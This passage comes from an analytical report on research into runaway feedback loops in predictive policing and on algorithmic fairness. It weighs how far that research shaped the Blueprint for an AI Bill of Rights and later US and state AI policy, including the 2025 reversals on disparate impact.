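These experiments all use previously collected data, so they cannot capture feedback loops like the patrol problem Friedler described. PredPol, a crime-forecasting program that the Los Angeles police and others used to direct patrols, treated crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the forecast for its area. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use in Oakland, California, and found that it would keep sending police to the same neighborhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues set out to explain why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

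Their model is an urn of colored balls. Suppose a town has two neighborhoods, North and South, and one patrol officer. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for North and black for South. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that color. The department aims to patrol each neighborhood in proportion to its share of the crime.

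If the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols, but the urn does not tend toward an even split. Its long-run mix is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 red balls and 40 black at the start, North will probably end up with between 50 and 70 percent of the patrols. The department will keep most of its initial imbalance, however long it collects data.

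If the rates differ, the result is worse. Say that the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to North and 11 percent of visits to South. South has 11/21 of the crime, so it should get 52.4 percent of the patrols. When it gets a share x of them, its expected share of newly recorded crimes is

$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x+0.10(1-x)}$$

| South's share of patrols | South's share of new records |
|---|---|
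| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 54.8% | 57.1% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

With equal patrols, the new records are exactly right. But once the department acts on them, South gets more visits, and its records reflect both its slightly higher crime rate and the extra visits. The new share is always larger than x unless x is 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, South's share of the patrols approaches 100 percent, although its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

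The proof concerns the very long run. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color, a rough calculation suggests that South would need on the order of a trillion recorded crimes to reach 90 percent of the patrols. The process is this slow because old records dilute the new ones and the rates are almost equal. It is much faster when the rates are further apart or when the software discards old data, as PredPol did by training on a limited period.

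### Crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crimes when residents call them. Those calls come from both neighborhoods wherever the officer is, so they pull the records back toward the true proportions. If residents report crime accurately and the department gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, South settles at about 53.6 percent of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4 percent.

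Some error remains because the discovered crimes still depend on where the officer went. It disappears only if the department ignores discovered crimes or the two neighborhoods have equal rates. Ensign and colleagues point out that forecasts are most useful when the rates differ, which is also when feedback distorts them.

### Correcting the inputs

The remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes, with a larger share discarded where police go more often. If South gets 90 percent of the patrols, the department discards each crime discovered there with a probability of 90 percent, and each one discovered in North with a probability of 10 percent. Over 1,000 days, the officer would find about 99 crimes in 900 visits to South and 10 in 100 visits to North. The department would keep, on average, 9.9 of the crimes from South and 9 from North, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10.

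This wastes most of the data, and the paper notes that a department could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from places with frequent patrols. Survey statisticians use the same idea when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Reported crimes don't need this adjustment because they don't depend on patrols. A department could use the correction with commercial software without knowing how the software works, because it only changes the input data.

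### The Oakland simulations

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with Lum and Isaac's data on drug crime in Oakland. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents to the area with the second most, and then to a randomly chosen area. They used past police records to set the starting number of balls, and estimates of drug use based on public health data in place of the true crime rate.

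| Area | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Random | 7 | 2.36 |

The random area had about 64 percent as much estimated drug use as the top area but barely 1 percent as many recorded incidents. If patrols were assigned in proportion to estimated drug use, the top area would get 56.7 percent of them in the first comparison and 61.0 percent in the second. The team ran each simulation 1,000 times, with each run covering 1,000 days, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of being deleted each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When the simulations used only discovered crimes, the top area ended up with all the patrols in both comparisons.

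Adding reported crimes with equal weight reduced the error. The model's formula gives the top area a share of about 60 percent in the first comparison and 66 percent in the second, both a few points too high. With the correction, the simulated shares settled around the right values.

The team then simulated a year of PredPol itself, 300 times for each comparison, using Lum and Isaac's version of the software. Uncorrected forecasts swung widely between runs and did not settle at the right proportions, while corrected forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right values.

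These are strong results about the model, but they don't show that a loop occurred in any real city. The paper's abstract says that such systems "have been empirically shown" to be prone to runaway feedback, but it relies on Lum and Isaac's simulation of what would happen if Oakland used PredPol. The model assumes that patrols follow the forecasts and do not deter crime. To find out whether a loop occurs in practice, researchers would need a department's patrol logs and a measure of crime that does not come from the police, such as a survey of victims.

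The correction also assumes that discovered and reported crimes track the true crime rate, which the authors call one of their most crucial assumptions. If North and South had equal crime, but officers in South searched people more aggressively and recorded twice as many offenses per visit, the correction would remove the effect of extra visits, but South would still appear to have twice as much crime. Only evidence about how officers in a particular city record crime and how residents report it could show how serious this problem is.

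In *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), the same five researchers instead present learning algorithms that account for missing feedback from the start. For policing, they prove that the number of crimes their algorithm misses beyond those missed by the best fixed deployment grows only with the square root of time, so the average daily excess shrinks toward zero. They prove a similar limit on mistakes in parole decisions, but that algorithm would release some prisoners at random, which they concede may not be tenable.

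## What the record shows about influence on policy

Friedler and Venkatasubramanian both joined OSTP in 2021 and helped write its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. This is good evidence that they influenced the document, but weaker evidence that their NSF-funded research did, because officials draw on more than their past papers. A citation would be the clearest sign that a paper influenced the Blueprint. Without one, a requirement that matched an unusual detail of the research would be some evidence of influence, but a shared topic would be very little.

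### Two posts at OSTP

Friedler was Assistant Director for Data and Democracy from July 2021 to December 2022. She lists two grants for "OSTP Data and Democracy Support", about $185,000 from the Ford Foundation and $189,000 from the MacArthur Foundation. She lists no NSF grant for this work, and according to the dates she gives, the 2016 award had ended in 2020. Private foundations, not NSF, therefore seem to have funded her move into government.

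Venkatasubramanian was Assistant Director for Science and Justice. He announced the appointment in May 2021, according to Brown CS News' *Suresh Venkatasubramanian Joins Brown CS And Brown's Data Science Initiative As Professor* (2021), and was due to start at Brown that fall. His Brown University profile, *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, describes him as "on deputation" to the administration, which suggests a temporary loan. The exact dates of his service are less clear than Friedler's, but he had left by March 8, 2023, when he told a Senate committee that he had recently finished (Venkatasubramanian, 2023). He said his portfolio had included developing the Blueprint, and Brown University credits him with co-authoring it.

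Friedler lists the Blueprint among her publications. She also wrote the White House's 2022 announcement of it with Ami Fields-Meyer and Alondra Nelson, a senior OSTP official.

Both researchers had previously served on a research advisory council for Philadelphia's courts, and Venkatasubramanian had also sat on a Utah state commission on privacy and discrimination. He told Brown CS News that going to the White House was not a move from theory to practice, because he saw the two as parts of one ecosystem. This supports the idea that he used his research there, but it does not show which parts.

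### What the Blueprint asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper with five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect privacy. People should know when a system is affecting them and, where appropriate, be able to turn to a human instead. A longer technical companion explains how to put each principle into practice.

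OSTP stated at the front of the Blueprint that the document was not binding, was not US government policy and created no rights enforceable in court. OSTP also said that the principles were not meant to limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement. A police department was therefore free to ignore the Blueprint's warnings about feedback loops.

OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as occurring when an automated system contributes to "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of race, sex, age or another legally protected classification. The definition covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the word "unjustified" allows for a defense like business necessity.

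Take the company whose classifier favored men because women in its applicant pool had longer employment gaps. Under the Blueprint, the company would consider such effects while designing the system and check whether its data represented the likely applicants. It would then look for proxies, attributes correlated closely enough with a protected attribute to stand in for it. If it found that employment gaps were a proxy for sex, it would remove them or look for an alternative. It would test for disparities before and after putting the classifier into use, and compare several models to find the one with the least adverse impact. If women still did worse, it would have to record the disparity and justify continuing, or reconsider using the classifier. It would also let outsiders evaluate the system and, where possible, publish the results. OSTP acknowledged that some of this went beyond existing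 law.

### Comparing the Blueprint with the research

None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites a paper from either BIGDATA award. OSTP does cite a 2021 article on algorithmic impact assessments by Andrew Selbst, who was first author on "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", and a report on the same subject from Data & Society, which shared the 2016 award. It also cites NSF's Fairness in AI program. The lack of a direct citation is not strong evidence against influence, because most of the notes support examples of harm or of existing policy, and a theorem about balanced error rates would not usually be cited for either. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian may also have been reluctant to cite themselves in a government document.

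The passage on proxies most resembles the 2015 paper. OSTP asked developers to test for correlation between demographic information and the other attributes in their data. Feldman and colleagues also proposed looking for information about the protected attribute in the other columns, but their certification method uses all those columns together to predict it. OSTP's wording suggests checking attributes separately, which could miss a case that certification could catch, such as the test scores and experience example, where two columns reveal sex only in combination.

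The remedies also differ. OSTP recommended removing a proxy or, at a minimum, keeping it from getting undue weight. The 2015 repair method instead keeps the attribute and adjusts its values by group. OSTP generally warned against using demographic information but made an exception for evaluating a system or countering discrimination. That exception would permit both certification and repair, but also most other fairness methods.

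OSTP asked for "a broad set of measures" in disparity testing, including performance for each group, parity between groups and calibration. Friedler and colleagues had compared such measures in their 2018 benchmark and concluded that a few would usually be enough. OSTP did not adopt the 80 percent rule or set any other numerical threshold. This is consistent with the abstraction paper's criticism of the rule, but OSTP had little reason to adopt a hiring guideline in a document that also covered health care, policing and schools.

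The discussion of feedback loops draws more clearly on other work. OSTP's example is a policing algorithm that "was found to repeatedly send police to neighborhoods they regularly visit", even when crime was not highest there. The note cites Lum and Isaac's Oakland study and a 2021 investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, but not Ensign and colleagues' urn model. OSTP's wording also obscures the fact that the Oakland study was a simulation.

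OSTP recommended labeling data that algorithms had derived from other data, such as earlier model outputs, and validating it carefully before reuse. This recommendation might miss the problem in the urn model, because an officer's report of a crime is a human observation, and a department might not label it as derived data even if software had sent the officer to that street. OSTP did not include Ensign and colleagues' correction for frequent patrols.

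The Blueprint has more overlap with the abstraction paper. OSTP wanted tests to include the people who operate a system or review its results, which addresses the framing trap of checking only the software. It said that each new deployment might need new testing, which addresses the portability trap. It also wanted developers to consider not deploying a system at all, much as Selbst and colleagues had advised in discussing solutionism. Some influence is plausible, because two of that paper's five authors worked on the Blueprint and the two documents are similar on several separate points. But these are also sensible precautions that experienced engineers or civil rights lawyers could have suggested.

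The Blueprint also warns that "unobservable targets may result in the inappropriate use of proxies". This is close to the distinction that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian drew in 2016 between the qualities that should matter and the measurements available. Here, however, OSTP cites a different source, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which showed that a widely used health care algorithm predicted patients' needs from their past costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, less had been spent on their care than on that of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs.

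### Where else the ideas could have come from

Existing civil rights law explains part of the chapter on discrimination. Choosing the model with the least adverse impact resembles the legal test for a less discriminatory alternative, and justifying any remaining disparity resembles the business necessity defense. OSTP could have taken both ideas from employment lawyers without reading any computer science research.

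Some governments had also acted already. OSTP cites a 2019 Idaho law that requires anyone proposing a pretrial risk assessment to show that it is free of bias against protected classes before the state uses it. The law also opens the records behind the tool to the public. In May 2022, the EEOC and the Department of Justice explained how hiring software could violate disability discrimination law.

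Many other people contributed to the Blueprint. OSTP spent a year collecting views through six public panels and meetings with companies, civil rights organizations and universities. It received 130 written responses to a request for information on biometric technology, and two related listening sessions drew more than 300 participants. Civil rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union took part, as did Google and Microsoft.

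Ideas that appear in the funded research could also have reached OSTP through the panels. Kristian Lum spoke at the one on criminal justice, so OSTP could have learned about the Oakland simulation directly from her. Panelists discussing social welfare systems warned that agencies can collect data from a community and then use it to reinforce inequality there, creating feedback loops. Venkatasubramanian gave the welcome at both panels, and Friedler gave the welcome at another panel, on AI and democratic values, which covered the design of non-discriminatory technology. These appearances confirm that both took an active part in the process, but the record does not show who drafted which passage.

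### The 2016 White House report

The Blueprint cites a report from the Obama White House as evidence that automated systems can worsen inequality. *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*, published in May 2016, used case studies from credit, hiring, higher education and criminal justice, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). The report divided the risks into problems with an algorithm's input data and problems with its inner workings, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*.

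The 2013 award could have contributed to this report, but the 2016 award could not, because it began in July, two months after the report was published. The disparate impact paper had been public since December 2014, and in April 2016 Friedler, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa presented a version for lawyers at Yale Law School. Friedler also gave a talk on biased data and algorithms at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that year.

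Officials therefore had opportunities to hear about the research, but civil rights groups had been raising the same subject since at least 2014. That year the Leadership Conference worked on it with 13 other organizations. *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, by Rieke, Robinson and Yu, describes a civil rights coalition's principles on surveillance, predictive analytics and automated decisions. The case for influence on the 2016 report is weak because it rests only on a shared subject and suitable timing. A citation of the research in the report's notes would strengthen the case considerably and would also give the research an indirect path to the Blueprint.

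### Testimony to the Senate

In March 2023, Venkatasubramanian testified about the risks of AI before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He asked Congress to write the Blueprint's main protections into law, including independent testing before and after deployment, and to apply them to private companies as well as government. None of his footnotes cites a paper from either award. He cites the same two sources on feedback loops as the Blueprint does, and he describes the policing example in nearly the same words. He had worked on the Blueprint and was recommending it in his testimony, so the two documents should not count as separate evidence.

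Venkatasubramanian told the senators that advocacy, journalism and "sociotechnical research", in which technical scholars work with social scientists and humanists, had uncovered all the harms he described. He said this research had been the most effective way to identify problems and propose solutions, including his own proposals. The 2016 award paid for work that fits this description, but he named neither the award nor NSF. He was also a researcher asking Congress to fund research, so he had an interest in making this claim. His testimony is a useful firsthand account of how he thought the field had shaped policy, but it does not link a particular rule to a particular paper.

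Friedler also lists less public work with legislators: a closed briefing to the US House AI Task Force in 2024, appearances before legislative committees in California and Maryland, and private conversations with the offices of six US senators about proposed legislation. Connecting this advice to the research would require drafts or correspondence showing what legislators changed after hearing it.

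### From the Blueprint to binding rules

Parts of the Blueprint's approach later became requirements for federal agencies. In February 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14091, which required agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, the Blueprint's term. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued Memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI. For systems that affected people's rights, agencies had to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce those that led to unlawful discrimination. They also had to consider whether a model could use other attributes as proxies for protected ones.

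Friedler and Brian Chen submitted comments on the draft of this memorandum in December 2023 for Data & Society. The comments are better evidence of influence than a shared subject, but showing whether OMB took their advice would require comparing the draft, the comments and the final text. In 2025 Friedler gave a talk at Berkeley's law school called "Research and Policy Leading to the OMB AI Guidance", and wrote a law journal article with Selbst on OMB's AI memoranda.

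Much of this policy was reversed in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January, and in April OMB replaced its 2024 guidance with Memorandum M-25-21. The new memorandum still requires testing before deployment, impact assessments and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI, but it drops the separate instructions on equity and demographic disparities. OMB argued that agencies needed fewer bureaucratic restrictions to adopt AI faster. Without those instructions, an agency can confirm that a system works well on average without learning that it works badly for one group.

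### The reversal on disparate impact

The administration also turned against the legal doctrine that the 2015 paper was based on. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, the doctrine treats unequal outcomes as a sign of discrimination even when nobody intended any and everyone had the same opportunity, which pressures employers to consider race in order to balance their numbers. The administration regards that as discrimination in itself.

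In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programs. It argued that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. The EEOC has similarly moved to rescind its guidelines.

The administration's argument has some force, especially when applied to repair, and is close to the problem in *Ricci*. But defenders of disparate impact reply that the doctrine does not require equal results, because an employer can justify a practice that the job needs. They also point out that a rule against only intentional discrimination would not cover neutral-looking practices that shut people out for no good reason. This objection is stronger when software is involved. In the employment-gap example, nobody at the company intended to disadvantage women, and there might be no evidence of intent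 to find.

An executive order also cannot repeal a statute. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, so workers can still sue over it even if federal agencies stop bringing such cases.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavors protected groups, which resembles the Blueprint's definition. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, and its terms have remained in dispute, so the 2024 text may not reflect what companies must do now. Illinois amended its civil rights law, effective January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The same concern about proxies appears in the 2015 paper, although lawyers had worried about zip codes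 long before it.

In a December 2025 order against state regulation of AI, Trump criticized Colorado's law, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. But whether closing a gap makes a result false depends on whether the records used to build the model are accurate or biased. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian had argued in 2016 that the data alone cannot show which.
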